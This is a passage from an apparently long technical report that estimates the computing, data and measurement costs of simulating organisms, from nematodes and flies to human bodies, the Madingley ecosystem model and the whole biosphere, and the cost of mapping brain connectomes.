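The roadmap puts the simulated worm's speed, curvature and wave frequency within 15% of a real worm's. But the run it describes lasts 15 milliseconds, and a crawling worm takes a second or more to complete one wave. OpenWorm has published a video of a longer run, which lasts 5 seconds. The roadmap also lists the software for checking movement as broken, so the 15% figure is weak evidence that the simulated worm moves like a real one.

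The worm's body takes far more computing than its brain. Suppose that Sibernetic needs 10^4 operations per particle per step, with steps of 5 microseconds. Both numbers are rough assumptions. Then the body takes

10^5 particles × 2 × 10^5 steps per second × 10^4 = 2 × 10^14 FLOP/s

which is over 100,000 times the figure for the worm's neurons and synapses. A two-week life would take about 2 × 10^20 FLOP, a negligible fraction of a large AI training run. But it would also take 2.4 × 10^11 steps in sequence, or nearly eight years at 1,000 steps per second.

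The surroundings can need more computing than the body. *Beyond locomotion* describes a swimming tadpole simulated with a version of Sibernetic. The tadpole is made of 14,141 particles and the water in its tank of 33.7 million, about 2,400 times as many.

In other worm models, the brain and body affect each other. Shlizerman and Kim (2019), in *Dynamic Worm*, connected 279 neurons to muscles and posture, and let forces on the body change the neurons' activity. BAAIWorm, a 2024 model, can sense an attractive target and move towards it. In *The embodied brain*, a review of models that join nervous systems to bodies, Wang-Chen and Ramdya (2026) judge BAAIWorm's movement consistent with experiments.

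OpenWorm's roadmap is a useful list of what is still missing. The working simulation covers 397 of the 959 cells and has no organs. The project plans to add three by mid-2027:

- the pharynx, which pumps in food three or four times a second
- the intestine, where a wave of calcium triggers defecation about every 50 seconds
- the egg-laying system, which is active for about two minutes after every twenty minutes of rest

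The project has set no date for simulating the full set of 959 cells. It plans to add growth from larva to adult, and most of the signalling inside cells, after that, but has not yet specified how to model them. These worm models currently include a nervous system, some muscles and a body shape, but not digestion, wound healing or defence against infection.

### Bodies with rigid parts

Insects have a hard outer skeleton, so a modeller can treat a fly's body as rigid parts connected by joints. NeuroMechFly and FlyBody, the two best-known fly models, both do this. If *q* is the list of joint angles, a physics program finds their accelerations *a* at each step from

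*M*(*q*) *a* = muscle forces + gravity + contact forces + joint stiffness and damping

where *M* describes how the body's mass resists each movement in its current posture (terms for the motion of the parts omitted). A fly has about 100 joint angles. At an assumed 10^5 operations per step and 10^4 steps per second, its body takes about 10^9 FLOP/s, less than a thousandth of the figure for its brain. So the mechanics of a body can take either much more computing than the brain or much less, depending mainly on whether the model has to follow soft tissue and fluid.

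According to Wang-Chen and Ramdya, NeuroMechFly uses simulated sight and smell to find its way around obstacles on rough ground. In another test, a visual system built from the fly's connectome guided one simulated fly as it chased another. FlyBody flies along a winding corridor, with air forces calculated from a simplified formula instead of a full fluid simulation. One group cut the spinal cord of a simulated lamprey, an experiment that would be hard to justify in a live animal, and found that feedback from local force sensors could keep it swimming.

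Much of the realistic movement comes from imitation learning, in which a neural network is trained until the simulated body reproduces recordings of a real animal. Realistic movement is therefore weak evidence that the model works like the animal. If the modeller has made the legs too heavy, the network can learn to push harder, and the simulated fly will still appear to walk normally. Muscles add to the problem, because an animal has more muscles than joint movements and many patterns of muscle activity produce the same step. Wang-Chen and Ramdya warn that plausible-looking results can create false confidence. They also note that modellers often leave muscle strength as a free parameter because it is hard to measure.

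### A beating heart

A heart model has to follow electricity as well as movement. Each beat starts as a wave of voltage that spreads through the muscle and makes it contract. The usual equation is the one for a neuron's voltage with an extra term for current from the surrounding tissue:

*C* ∂*V*/∂*t* = ∇·(*D*∇*V*) − (currents through the ion channels)

The new quantity, *D*, describes how easily current flows through the tissue in each direction.

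A rough estimate for a human heart starts with 300 cubic centimetres of muscle, divided into cubes 0.2 millimetres wide. That makes about 4 × 10^7 cubes. With steps of 0.02 milliseconds and 1,000 operations per cube per step, the heart takes

4 × 10^7 × 5 × 10^4 × 10^3 = 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s

or about 15 Rubin chips at their peak 32-bit speed. This covers only the electrical activity, and the contraction of the muscle and the flow of blood would add to it.

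The figure is low because each cube represents a few hundred muscle cells. This is reasonable because neighbouring heart cells share current through gap junctions and fire at almost the same time. If every tissue could be simulated this way, simulating a 70-litre body would take about 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s, similar to the event-driven estimate for the brain.

Averaging works less well in other tissues. An immune response can begin with a few cells that carry the right receptor, and a cancer can begin with a single cell. A model that stores only the average cell in each cube would miss both.

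Organ models are already useful for narrower purposes. Wang-Chen and Ramdya describe a model of the human oesophagus that reproduced the abnormal movements seen in patients with swallowing disorders and suggested possible causes.

### One agent for every cell

Agent-based models represent each cell separately but very simply. Each cell is an agent, a small record of its position, its size and perhaps a state such as "dividing". At each step, the program checks each agent's neighbors and applies a few rules, such as moving the agent away if it is crowded or dividing it if it has grown large enough.

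BioDynaMo, one of the fastest programs for such models, can simulate about 1.7 billion agents on a single server, roughly the number of cells in one or two cubic centimetres of tissue. *TeraAgent* (Breitwieser, Hesam and colleagues, 2025) extends it to many servers. It divides space into regions, assigns each region to a different group of processors, and copies the agents near each border to the processors handling the neighbouring region.

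They ran two very large tests on the Dutch national supercomputer:

| Agents | Processor cores | Memory | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 102.4 billion | 24,576 | 40 terabytes | 7.1 seconds |
| 501.5 billion | 84,096 | 92 terabytes | 147 seconds |

The second test was much slower because Breitwieser and colleagues had to turn off every optimisation that used extra memory. Each test ran for only ten steps, and they present both as demonstrations of capacity. Their evidence of realism comes from smaller models, including a simulated ball of tumour cells whose growth matched laboratory measurements.

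A human body has 3 × 10^13 to 4 × 10^13 cells, or 60 to 80 times as many as the larger test had agents. At 10^10 FLOP/s per core, the smaller and faster test used up to 1.7 × 10^4 FLOP per agent per step. For 3.5 × 10^13 cells, one step would take

3.5 × 10^13 × 1.7 × 10^4 = 6 × 10^17 FLOP

If each step represents a minute of life, which would suit cell division better than nerve signals, running the simulation in real time would take 10^16 FLOP/s. It would need 6,000 to 14,000 terabytes of memory, several times more than a human brain model. With 8.4 million cores and no loss of efficiency, simulating a year would take about six weeks. But efficiency would probably drop a lot, because it fell to between 32% and 49% when Breitwieser and colleagues went from one server to 128 while keeping the number of agents per server constant.

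Such a model would still be far from simulating a person. Agents in TeraAgent respond only to their immediate surroundings, but blood carries hormones and immune cells throughout the body, so the model would also need to include circulation. TeraAgent also can't yet run BioDynaMo's neuron models, in which agents change their neighbours. Those models can use several hundred agents for one neuron. At 400 agents per neuron, the brain's 86 billion neurons would need 3.4 × 10^13 agents, about as many as there are cells in the body.

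### From one agent per cell to every atom

The same body needs vastly more computing if each cell contains its own chemistry. The reaction-level estimate for a human cell was 5 × 10^24 FLOP per day, or about 6 × 10^19 FLOP/s. For the whole body:

3.5 × 10^13 cells × 6 × 10^19 = 2 × 10^33 FLOP/s

At the level of atoms, with 10^14 atoms per cell, 5 × 10^14 steps per second and 5 × 10^4 operations per atom per step:

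3.5 × 10^13 × 10^14 × 5 × 10^14 × 5 × 10^4 ≈ 10^47 FLOP/s

Zanichelli and colleagues put the worm's volume at 2 to 6 million cubic micrometres. At 4 million, the same calculation gives about 4 × 10^17 atoms, or 4,000 times the number in one of these human cells.

| Level | Worm, FLOP/s | Human, FLOP/s | The measurement behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One simple agent per cell | 3 × 10^5 | 10^16 | time per step for 102.4 billion agents |
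| One reaction-level model per cell | 2 × 10^23 | 2 × 10^33 | running time of the JCVI-syn3A model |
| Every atom | 10^37 | 10^47 | speed of molecular dynamics programs on much smaller systems |

The measurements in the last column come from real runs, and everything else in the table is extrapolation. Nobody has simulated a whole worm or a whole human at any of the three levels.

The 10^27 FLOP used in one of the largest AI training runs would simulate about 3,000 years of a human body made of simple agents, but only half a microsecond with a reaction-level model in every cell. At the level of atoms, a single time step would take about as much arithmetic as 175,000 such training runs. The same 10^27 FLOP would simulate over an hour of the worm's reactions, but a two-week life would need nearly 300 times as much.

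The atom-level figure for a human is the less uncertain of the two larger estimates because it depends mostly on the number of atoms. A 70-kilogram body has about 7 × 10^27 atoms, twice the number used here, partly because much of its water lies outside the cells.

The reaction-level figure could be off by much more. If the model has to follow the full motion of every chromosome, each cell with DNA needs about 1,000 times as much computing. Around four-fifths of human cells are red blood cells, which have no DNA, so the total would rise about 200-fold, to 4 × 10^35 FLOP/s. Resident bacteria would add only about 0.2% to the original estimate, even if each of the 4 × 10^13 needed as much computing as *E. coli*.

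Simple agents need 17 powers of ten less computing than reaction-level cells because the modeller works out their behaviour in advance. For example, an agent may divide when it has enough room and oxygen because the modeller wrote that rule. If the modeller adds a drug that blocks one enzyme, the agents will keep dividing as before unless the modeller also works out how the drug changes the rule. A reaction-level model can calculate the drug's effect on a cell's metabolism from the enzyme's measured rate with the drug present.

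## Simulating ecosystems and the biosphere

Simulating all the animals on Earth can take less computing than simulating one bacterium, because ecosystem models leave out cells, organs and brains. Most store averages for large groups of organisms and calculate how those averages change, without representing individuals. Replacing the groups with individual organisms built from molecules or atoms increases the computing required by a factor of up to 10^50.

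### What each kind of model treats as a unit

The simplest ecosystem models store one number for each species, its abundance. In the generalised Lotka-Volterra equations, the abundance *x*ᵢ of species *i* changes at the rate

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ + Σ *a*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ)

where *r*ᵢ is how fast the species grows when nothing limits it, and *a*ᵢⱼ is the effect that species *j* has on it. If foxes eat rabbits, the effect of foxes on rabbits is negative and the effect of rabbits on foxes is positive. *Network impact of a single-time-point microbial sample* uses these equations to simulate communities of microbes. With 1,000 species, one step takes about 2 million operations, so a laptop could simulate a year in daily steps in well under a second.

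These equations ignore the size and age of each organism. Size matters in a forest because tall trees shade short ones. Individual-based forest models therefore follow each tree on a small plot. The program calculates how much light reaches each tree through the leaves above it, and when a tall tree dies, the seedlings underneath grow faster.

Global vegetation models cover whole continents by ignoring species and grouping similar plants. LPJ-GUESS, for example, sorts plants into functional types by traits such as leaf shape and shade tolerance, then groups trees of the same type and age into cohorts. The model computes photosynthesis daily and growth once a year, in 30 sample patches per grid cell (Krause, Anthoni and colleagues, 2025, *Modelling herbivory impacts on vegetation structure and productivity*).

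Ocean plankton multiply within days, so modellers usually treat them as stocks. The simplest models have one stock each of nutrients, plant plankton and animal plankton in every volume of water, and rules for the flows between them. Fisheries models add larger animals. *StrathE2E2* (Heath, Speirs and colleagues, 2020) describes a model of coastal seas that extends from nutrients up to birds and mammals. The model averages over species, ages and locations so it can run quickly.

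| Model | One unit | What the program stores for it |
|---|---|---|
| Food-web equations | a species | abundance |
| Individual-based forest model | a tree | species and size |
| Global vegetation model | plants of one type and age | carbon, nitrogen and height |
| Ocean plankton model | all plankton of one kind in a volume of water | total mass |
| Madingley | identical animals in one grid cell | number, body mass and reserves for reproduction |

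### How the Madingley model works

Most of these models cover one region or one part of the food web. *Time to model all life on Earth* (Purves, 2013) called on ecologists to build general ecosystem models, which would apply the same rules to every habitat, much as climate models apply the same physics everywhere. Microsoft Research and a conservation centre of the United Nations Environment Programme had already built a prototype called Madingley. Harfoot, Newbold and colleagues (2014) published the full model in *Emergent Global Patterns of Ecosystem Structure and Function*.

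Madingley sorts animals into 19 groups instead of species, according to whether they live on land or at sea, what they eat, whether they are warm-blooded, and whether they breed once or repeatedly. Within a group, animals differ only in numerical traits such as body mass, which ranges from 10 micrograms for plankton to 150 tonnes for the largest whales. A cohort is a set of identical animals in the same grid cell, such as 10,000 plant-eaters that weigh 50 kilograms each.

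For global runs, Harfoot and colleagues divided the Earth's surface between 65° north and 65° south into grid cells two degrees wide, or about 220 kilometres at the equator. Each grid cell starts with about 1,000 cohorts, and each step covers a month. The program first adds the month's plant growth, using climate to calculate it on land and satellite estimates at sea. It then updates each cohort in random order.

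The update begins with metabolism. According to Purves, an animal's energy use is proportional to its body mass raised to a power of about 0.7, so an animal 1,000 times heavier uses only about 126 times as much energy. Temperature also matters, because cold-blooded land animals are active only when the air is warm enough.

The cohort then feeds. In simplified form, the number of prey that each predator eats per day is

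*a n*² / (1 + *a h n*²)

where *n* is the density of prey, *a* measures how well the predator searches, and *h* is the time it takes to handle one catch. When prey are scarce, the predator eats very few of them. When prey are plentiful, the rate levels off at 1/*h*, so a predator that needs two days per catch never eats more than 15 animals in a 30-day month. The predator is most likely to catch prey of a preferred size relative to its own. Herbivores use a similar formula for plants.

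The program combines these results to get the new body mass *M* of each animal in the cohort:

*M*(new) = *M* + food absorbed − energy used − mass set aside for reproduction

Young animals put all their surplus into growth. Adults store it, and once the store is large enough, they produce a new cohort of offspring. Some animals in each cohort then die of starvation, old age or background causes such as disease, and other cohorts may eat some of the rest.

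Finally, cohorts can move to neighbouring grid cells, always as a whole. Young animals disperse at random, adults leave when they are starving or too few to breed, and ocean currents carry plankton. When breeding and movement raise the number of cohorts in a cell above a set limit, the program merges the most similar ones.

### The computing for a planet of cohorts

Purves estimated that an ordinary laptop would take about 47 billion years to simulate every multicellular animal in a one-degree grid cell for a century. Simulating cohorts instead of individual animals took 10 hours, which is 4 × 10^13 times faster. If the prototype had about 1,000 cohorts and the running time is proportional to the number of animals or cohorts simulated, the grid cell would contain 4 × 10^16 animals, or roughly 3 million per square metre. That is plausible, because a square metre of soil can hold millions of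 microscopic worms.

At 10^10 FLOP/s for a laptop processor, 10 hours is 3.6 × 10^14 FLOP. The global model has 11,700 cells, so a century of the planet's animals takes about

11,700 × 3.6 × 10^14 = 4 × 10^18 FLOP

or a fifth of the arithmetic for one cell cycle of JCVI-syn3A. Running the model in real time would take only 1.3 × 10^9 FLOP/s, close to the figure for a worm's brain. This assumes that a cell in the published model takes as long as one in the prototype, and a tenfold error would hardly matter.

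Most of the remaining computation probably comes from feeding, because a predator can meet every other cohort in its grid cell. Doubling the number of cohorts roughly quadruples the number of pairs. Researchers therefore lower the limit on cohorts per cell when they want to cover a larger area, but this may affect the results. Harfoot and colleagues found that the limit affected the total mass of each feeding group unless it was above 1,000.

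### What Madingley gets right and wrong

Harfoot and colleagues ran the model for 1,000 years at four sites, two on land and two at sea. Within a century, the mass of plants, herbivores, omnivores and carnivores settled into a steady pattern at every site, and none of these groups died out. In detailed runs, herbivores weighed 0.98% as much as plants on land and 63% as much at sea, compared with medians of 0.93% and 52% from field measurements. Nobody had set these ratios in the program, so the agreement is good evidence that its rules are roughly right.

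Other results matched the comparison figures less closely. In the global run, the ocean ratio was 189% instead of 52%. At two coastal sites, the ratio of herbivores to plants was a thousand times higher than measured. Large herbivores at the Ugandan site had four to six times the mass found in a field study. In a productive part of the North Atlantic, plankton numbers rose and fell chaotically within each season, mainly because a one-month step is too long for organisms that multiply in days. Daily steps made plankton numbers more stable but took too much computing for long runs.

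The model matched field data better in savannahs than in forests, where it usually had too many animals for the amount of plant matter. Harfoot and colleagues suggest that this is because Madingley treats each grid cell as perfectly mixed. In a real forest, many leaves are out of reach and prey can hide. The mismatch may also come from the field data, because forest animals are hard to count and people, who are absent from the simulation, have killed many large herbivores.

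The model also has no freshwater habitats, coral reefs or seagrass, and no animals that eat dead matter. Its smallest land animals weigh 0.4 milligrams, which excludes most mites and many insects. Its animals can't hibernate or deliberately head for better feeding grounds.

A stricter test is whether the model responds correctly to an intervention. Hoeks, Tucker and colleagues (2021) used *MadingleyR*, a version of the model that runs on a laptop, to remove all warm-blooded herbivores over 100 kilograms from a simulated Serengeti. The large carnivores disappeared, while small herbivores and medium-sized carnivores increased. The direction of each change makes ecological sense. But Hoeks and colleagues ran this simulation to demonstrate the software and did not compare the results with a real removal, so it provides little evidence about whether the sizes of the changes are right.

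### What followed the 2013 call

Since then, researchers have mostly extended Madingley or used it to study particular pressures on ecosystems. *Model-based impact analysis of climate change and land-use intensification on trophic networks* (Neumann, 2024) applied it to regions of Brazil, Namibia, Finland and France, and found that intensive land use harmed warm-blooded animals in all four.

Krause and colleagues connected Madingley to LPJ-GUESS, so that animals eat the simulated leaves each month, which changes how the plants grow. They simulated Europe and Africa from 1901 to 2014. Adding animals reduced the carbon stored in plants by 9.7% overall and by 42% in the northern forests. The 42% figure could be too high, because the original Madingley model tended to have too many forest herbivores. To reduce computation, they limited each grid cell to 500 cohorts, but the original model's results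 still depended on the limit at that level.

*Species Richness and Speciation Rates for all Terrestrial Animals* (Fernandes, Hintzen and colleagues, 2025) uses Madingley to estimate how many species of land animals exist, although the model doesn't represent species. It combines the model's counts of animals of each size and diet with a theory that links the number of individuals to the number of species and the rate at which new species form. It sets the rates with data on birds and mammals, extends them to cold-blooded animals, and arrives at 1.03 to 2.92 million species. The estimate agrees with earlier ones, but it assumes that rates for birds and mammals also suit insects.

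A newer project, the Virtual Ecosystem, aims for more detail in a smaller area. In *New insights to be gained from a Virtual Ecosystem*, Ewers, Cook and colleagues criticise Madingley for its very simple plants and its lack of microbes. Their model will include plants, animals, soil microbes and the local climate, and track the energy, water, carbon, nitrogen and phosphorus that pass between them. It has about 100 quantities to predict, about 100 processes and more than 300 links between them, with a basic resolution of one hectare and one month. The first version represents a rainforest in Malaysia where ecologists have already measured many of these quantities. It still groups organisms by their role in the ecosystem.

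The European Union has also funded "digital twins", models that researchers update as new observations arrive. Its Destination Earth programme concentrates on weather and climate. The Biodiversity Digital Twin project, which began in 2022, built prototypes for narrower questions, such as how honeybee colonies and grasslands respond to changing conditions. Machine-learning models in ecology mostly predict where species live, using recorded sightings and maps of the environment. These predictions can be very useful to conservationists, but predicting that foxes live in a wood is much easier than simulating how they affect the rabbit population.

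### Replacing the averages with animals

Madingley represents a herd with the same few variables whether it has 100 animals or a million. It does not model guts, immune systems or brains. When a herd goes hungry and its body mass falls below a threshold, the program may move the whole cohort to another grid cell. This can be enough detail to predict the total mass of herbivores in a region. But as with the simple agents in a body model, the modeller would have to specify the effect of a new virus. A Madingley simulation meant to preserve life would also not preserve any particular species, or any animal with experiences or a history of its own.

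Purves's estimate of 47 billion years gives the computing needed to follow each animal separately while keeping the rules equally simple. A century in one grid cell would take 1.5 × 10^28 FLOP, or 15 times the arithmetic in the largest AI training runs. The Earth's surface has room for about 41,000 cells of that size, so the whole planet would take

41,000 × 4.7 × 10^18 = 2 × 10^23 FLOP/s

if animals were equally dense everywhere. The arithmetic in one of the largest AI training runs would simulate about 80 minutes.

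Animals with nervous systems would take much more. A common rough estimate is that 10^19 insects are alive at any time. If each had a brain like the fruit fly's, simulated with neurons and synapses at 4.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s, the total would be

10^19 × 4.5 × 10^12 = 4.5 × 10^31 FLOP/s

or 45,000 of the largest AI training runs per simulated second. An event-driven program might need only a tenth as much. The weakest assumption is that a fruit fly is a typical insect, since many insects are smaller, while ants and bees have larger brains. These insects would also still have no biochemistry.

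### Counting cells and DNA

An estimate that includes biochemistry has to start with how much life there is. Landenmark, Forgan and Cockell (2015), in *An Estimate of the Total DNA in the Biosphere*, combined surveys of living mass with typical cell masses and genome sizes:

| Group | Cells | Base pairs of DNA |
|---|---|---|
| Bacteria and archaea | 5 × 10^30 | 1.6 × 10^37 |
| Plants | 2.4 × 10^28 | 3.6 × 10^37 |
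| Animals | 1.3 × 10^26 | 4.2 × 10^35 |

The total, including fungi, viruses and other single-celled organisms, is 5.3 × 10^37 base pairs of DNA, give or take about two-thirds. Plants have more than twice as much DNA as bacteria and archaea, with only 1/200 as many cells. Later counts of microbes are lower, at around 10^30 cells.

Landenmark and colleagues compare the biosphere to a supercomputer that processes information by transcription, the copying of DNA into RNA. They assume a copying speed of 30 bases per second:

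5.3 × 10^37 × 30 = 1.6 × 10^39 nucleotide operations per second

They present this figure as a potential maximum and stress that cells copy only a small part of their DNA at any moment. It is too high even for a maximum. The calculation applies the speed of one DNA-copying enzyme, 30 bases per second, to every base pair, which would require one enzyme per base pair. That many enzymes could not fit, because each covers dozens of base pairs.

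The figure also doesn't measure the computing needed for a simulation. The same formula gives 1.6 × 10^7 operations per second for the 543,000 base pairs of JCVI-syn3A, but the reaction-level model of that cell takes about 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s, or about 200 million FLOP for each nucleotide operation. The model has to calculate metabolism and the movement of molecules, which happen in a real cell without arithmetic.

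### Every reaction in the biosphere

The simplest reaction-level estimate gives every cell on Earth the same computing as JCVI-syn3A:

10^30 cells × 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s = 3 × 10^45 FLOP/s

With Landenmark and colleagues' count of 5 × 10^30 cells, the total would be five times higher.

The weakest assumption is that JCVI-syn3A is a typical cell. It is one of the smallest cells known, and the computing needed grows with volume. An *E. coli* cell, at one cubic micrometre, would take about 10^17 FLOP/s. A widely used estimate puts the carbon in all living things at 550 billion tonnes. Carbon makes up about half of dry living matter, and if living tissue is half water, the total mass is about 2 × 10^12 tonnes. At the density of water, that is 2 × 10^30 cubic micrometres:

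2 × 10^30 × 10^17 = 2 × 10^47 FLOP/s

This is probably too high, because plants make up most of the mass, and much of a tree is wood made of dead cell walls.

Cells in nature are also much less active than bacteria in a laboratory. *The metabolic rate of the biosphere and its components* (Hoehler, 2023) reports that life deep in marine sediment uses about 100,000 times less energy per gram of carbon than the ocean's photosynthetic organisms. A program might need less computing if it skipped the periods when little happens in nearly dormant cells, as event-driven brain models do between spikes. The JCVI-syn3A model would not do this automatically, because its molecules keep hopping between cubes even when few reactions take place.

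The estimate leaves out the work of building a model for each species. Running the JCVI-syn3A model 10^30 times would simulate only copies of one laboratory bacterium, whereas a biosphere contains many species, each with its own enzymes and reaction rates. Biologists have not described most of these species.

### Every atom in the biosphere

The atom-level estimate starts from the same mass. A gram of water contains 10^23 atoms, and living tissue has a similar number. So 2 × 10^12 tonnes, or 2 × 10^18 grams, contains about 2 × 10^41 atoms. With 5 × 10^14 steps per second and 5 × 10^4 FLOP to move one atom through one step:

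2 × 10^41 × 5 × 10^14 × 5 × 10^4 = 5 × 10^60 FLOP/s

If living tissue is three-quarters water, the figure doubles to 10^61, so the estimate of the number of atoms is fairly reliable. The least reliable assumption is that an ordinary force field, which leaves out chemical reactions, would be accurate enough. Including reactions with a learned force field might multiply the total by 10 to 100.

The calculation also leaves out the organisms' surroundings, which affect them. The oceans alone weigh about 700,000 times as much as all living things, and simulating every atom of seawater as well would take more than 10^66 FLOP/s. A sensible modeller would treat most of the water as a fluid, but would then have to decide how far around each microbe to simulate the water atom by atom.

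| What the model follows | FLOP/s for the planet | Largest AI training runs per simulated second |
|---|---|---|
| Cohorts of animals | 10^9 | 10^-18 |
| Every animal, as a simple agent | 2 × 10^23 | 0.0002 |
| A fly-like brain for every insect | 5 × 10^31 | 50,000 |
| Reactions in every cell | 3 × 10^45 to 2 × 10^47 | 3 × 10^18 to 2 × 10^20 |
| Every atom in every organism | 5 × 10^60 to 10^61 | 5 × 10^33 to 10^34 |

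Only the first row describes a simulation that anyone has run. The other rows come from multiplying measurements or estimates for much smaller systems by counts of animals, cells or atoms, on the assumption that a computer could run all the parts together without slowing down. The biosphere, by contrast, uses roughly 3 × 10^15 watts, if Hoehler's average of 0.005 watts per gram of carbon applies to all 550 billion tonnes of carbon in living things.

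## Measuring the starting state, and how fast a copy diverges

Even a computer that reached 10^61 FLOP/s couldn't simulate the biosphere, because nobody knows where the biosphere's atoms are or how most of its species live. Any faithful copy needs a starting state and the rules by which that state changes (the first *x* and the *f* in the definition of an emulation). Both have to come from measurements, and for a large brain those measurements currently cost far more than the computer.

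### What a brain map costs

To map a connectome, researchers preserve a dead brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people proofread the result for places where the software has split one neuron or merged two.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first worm connectome, from 1986, cost $16,500 per neuron in 2025 dollars, and that recent work on larval zebrafish costs about $100 per neuron. Schons gives figures for larger brains, including a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity.

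| Map | Neurons | Total cost | Cost per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, 1986 | 302 | about $5 million | $16,500 |
| Larval zebrafish, recent | about 100,000 | about $10 million | $100 |
| Mouse, Wellcome estimate | 70 million | $7 to 21 billion | $100 to 300 |
| Mouse, Schons's estimate | 70 million | low hundreds of millions | a few dollars |
| Human, Schons's estimate | 86 billion | about $100 billion | about $1 |

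In the Wellcome estimate, 20 electron microscopes run for about five years, and the whole project takes up to 17 years. Imaging accounts for only $200 million to $300 million of the cost. Nearly all the rest is for proofreading, because a person can take 40 hours or more to proofread one mouse neuron. Schons puts current proofreading costs for rodents at about $1,000 per neuron, or $70 billion for a mouse, so the total could exceed the Wellcome range.

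Schons's much lower estimate assumes that software will soon do almost all the proofreading. PATHFINDER, a tracing program from Google, reduces the human work about 80-fold. E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, gives each neuron its own combination of proteins, which dyes make visible as a distinct colour. If proofreading became free, the Wellcome estimate would fall to the cost of imaging, which is close to Schons's figure. The drop is plausible, but the largest piece of mouse brain that anyone has mapped this way is one cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain.

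For a human brain, Schons multiplies the mouse figure by about 1,000. The result agrees with the summary by Zanichelli and colleagues, which projects a cost of about $1 per neuron by 2030. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse's, so imaging it at the Wellcome rate would take 240,000 microscope-years. A newer method could be much faster. It expands the tissue to as much as 20 times its width, which makes the synapses visible under ordinary light microscopes.

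The 34,000 H100 chips needed to hold a human brain model would cost about $1 billion, at roughly $30,000 each, which is a hundredth of the cost of the map.

Schons also guesses that a complete emulation, including the recordings of brain activity needed to set its parameters, would cost about $1 billion for a mouse in the 2030s and tens of billions for a human by the late 2040s. The human figure is lower than the estimate for the map alone, probably because the map estimate uses today's equipment prices. Schons thinks the mouse could easily cost ten times as much and take ten years longer, and the human could easily take 20 to 50 years longer. These would be generic brains pieced together from many individuals, not emulations of one particular person (uploads).

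### How many bits a copy needs

A mouse brain has a volume of about 500 cubic millimetres. Divided into cubes 10 nanometres wide, with 2 bytes for each, it produces

5 × 10^17 cubes × 2 bytes = 10^18 bytes

or one exabyte (a million terabytes). Zanichelli and colleagues put a human brain at 2,000 to 2,800 exabytes. Software can compress such images as much as 128-fold without spoiling the tracing, which would leave about 20.

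The wiring itself takes up far less space. Suppose that the record lists each neuron's outgoing synapses. Naming the receiving neuron takes 37 bits, because 2^37 is the first power of two above 86 billion. With another 13 bits for the synapse's strength and delay, the connectome needs

1.7 × 10^14 synapses × 50 bits = 8.5 × 10^15 bits

or about 1,000 terabytes, around two million times less than the raw images. This leaves out the molecules. If a model also needed the amounts of 100 substances at every synapse, at 8 bits each, the record would be 17 times larger. It would also be much harder to obtain, since electron microscopes show few molecular details and the best light-microscope methods can label only about 20 proteins in the same tissue.

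For a cell recorded atom by atom, about 100 bits per atom is enough to store its position to a hundredth of a nanometre, its velocity and its chemical type. JCVI-syn3A then needs

6 × 10^9 atoms × 100 bits = 6 × 10^11 bits

or 75 gigabytes, which would fit on a phone. A human cell with 10^14 atoms needs 10^16 bits, slightly more than the connectome of an entire human brain.

No instrument can record the full starting state of a living cell, so modellers invent a plausible one. For the half-width model of JCVI-syn3A, Westendorp and colleagues chose the contents from measured amounts of each substance, then used a program to pack 7,193 proteins, 554 RNA structures and 34,693 small molecules into the free space. This is reasonable for a typical cell, since water molecules and small proteins soon mix anyway, but it can't reproduce a particular cell.

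An invented starting state can also determine the result. *Abundant positively-charged proteins underlie JCVI-Syn3A's expanded nucleoid and ribosome distribution* points out that earlier models placed the ribosomes first and then fitted the DNA into the remaining space. The DNA would therefore spread through the whole cell even if the model left out the forces that spread it in a real cell.

### Rules that nobody has measured

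Biologists don't know how every part works even in the simplest cells. JCVI-syn3A is a sturdier version of an earlier minimal bacterium, JCVI-syn3.0, with 19 genes put back. *Data Incompleteness May form a Hard-to-Overcome Barrier to Decoding Life's Mechanism* notes that JCVI-syn3.0's makers could not give a specific function for 149 of its 473 genes. Ten years later, Mushegian, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026) report in *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides* that about 15% of its proteins are still unexplained. They compared the sequences and predicted shapes of 56 unexplained proteins with those of known ones, and suggested functions for about a quarter. One is probably a transporter in the cell membrane, but it could carry either sugars or the building blocks of DNA and RNA. To build a whole-cell model, biologists would need to know which it carries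 and how fast.

*Investigation of Genome Biology by Synthetic Genome Engineering* reports that JCVI-syn3A has 30 essential genes of unknown function. The simulated cell divides on schedule without whatever these genes do, so it would probably carry on as before if one were deleted from the model, even though the same deletion would kill the real bacterium. The model therefore clearly fails to respond to an intervention as the real system would.

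A brain's parameters are hard to determine because many sets of them fit the same recording. Suppose neurons A and B both connect to neuron C and always fire together, and C's voltage rises by 10 millivolts each time. A and B might contribute 5 millivolts each, or 10 and 0, or 15 and −5. A longer recording of the same behaviour can't distinguish these cases, but briefly silencing A can, because when B fires alone, C's voltage will rise by 5 millivolts, stay the same or fall by 5.

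Something similar happened with an Allen Institute model of the mouse visual cortex, which contains about 52,000 detailed neurons. Its builders adjusted the connections until the neurons fired much as they do in recordings. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a later study that compared the model with a different measurement, the pattern of electric currents across the layers of the cortex. The model's pattern didn't match, so the researchers had to change connection strengths and add feedback from other areas.

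Zanichelli and colleagues want to determine such parameters with optogenetics, in which researchers genetically alter neurons so that light switches them on or off. They could use the connectome to choose neurons, stimulate them one at a time and record how the others respond. This would map which neurons influence which, and how strongly. The worm experiment that covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about a quarter of all possible pairs, began such a map.

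In mammals, this approach runs into physical limits. Light scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes can pick out single cells only in the top 1 to 1.5 millimetres of a mouse's brain, and the largest recordings cover about one million of its 70 million neurons. Optogenetics cannot currently be used on single neurons in living people. Zanichelli and colleagues propose learning from small animals how a neuron's shape and molecules determine its behaviour, then using those relationships to estimate the parameters of larger brains. Schons calls the idea speculative and surprisingly underexplored. If it fails, a perfect map of a human brain would not provide enough information to simulate that brain.

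The known rules are least complete for ecosystems. Biologists have not described most microbial species, let alone measured how they affect one another. For 1,000 species, even the simple food-web equations include about a million of these effects.

### How small errors grow

Suppose that someone had the right rules and a very good measurement of the starting state. In a chaotic system, the small remaining error would still grow exponentially at first:

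error after time *t* = starting error × e^(*λt*)

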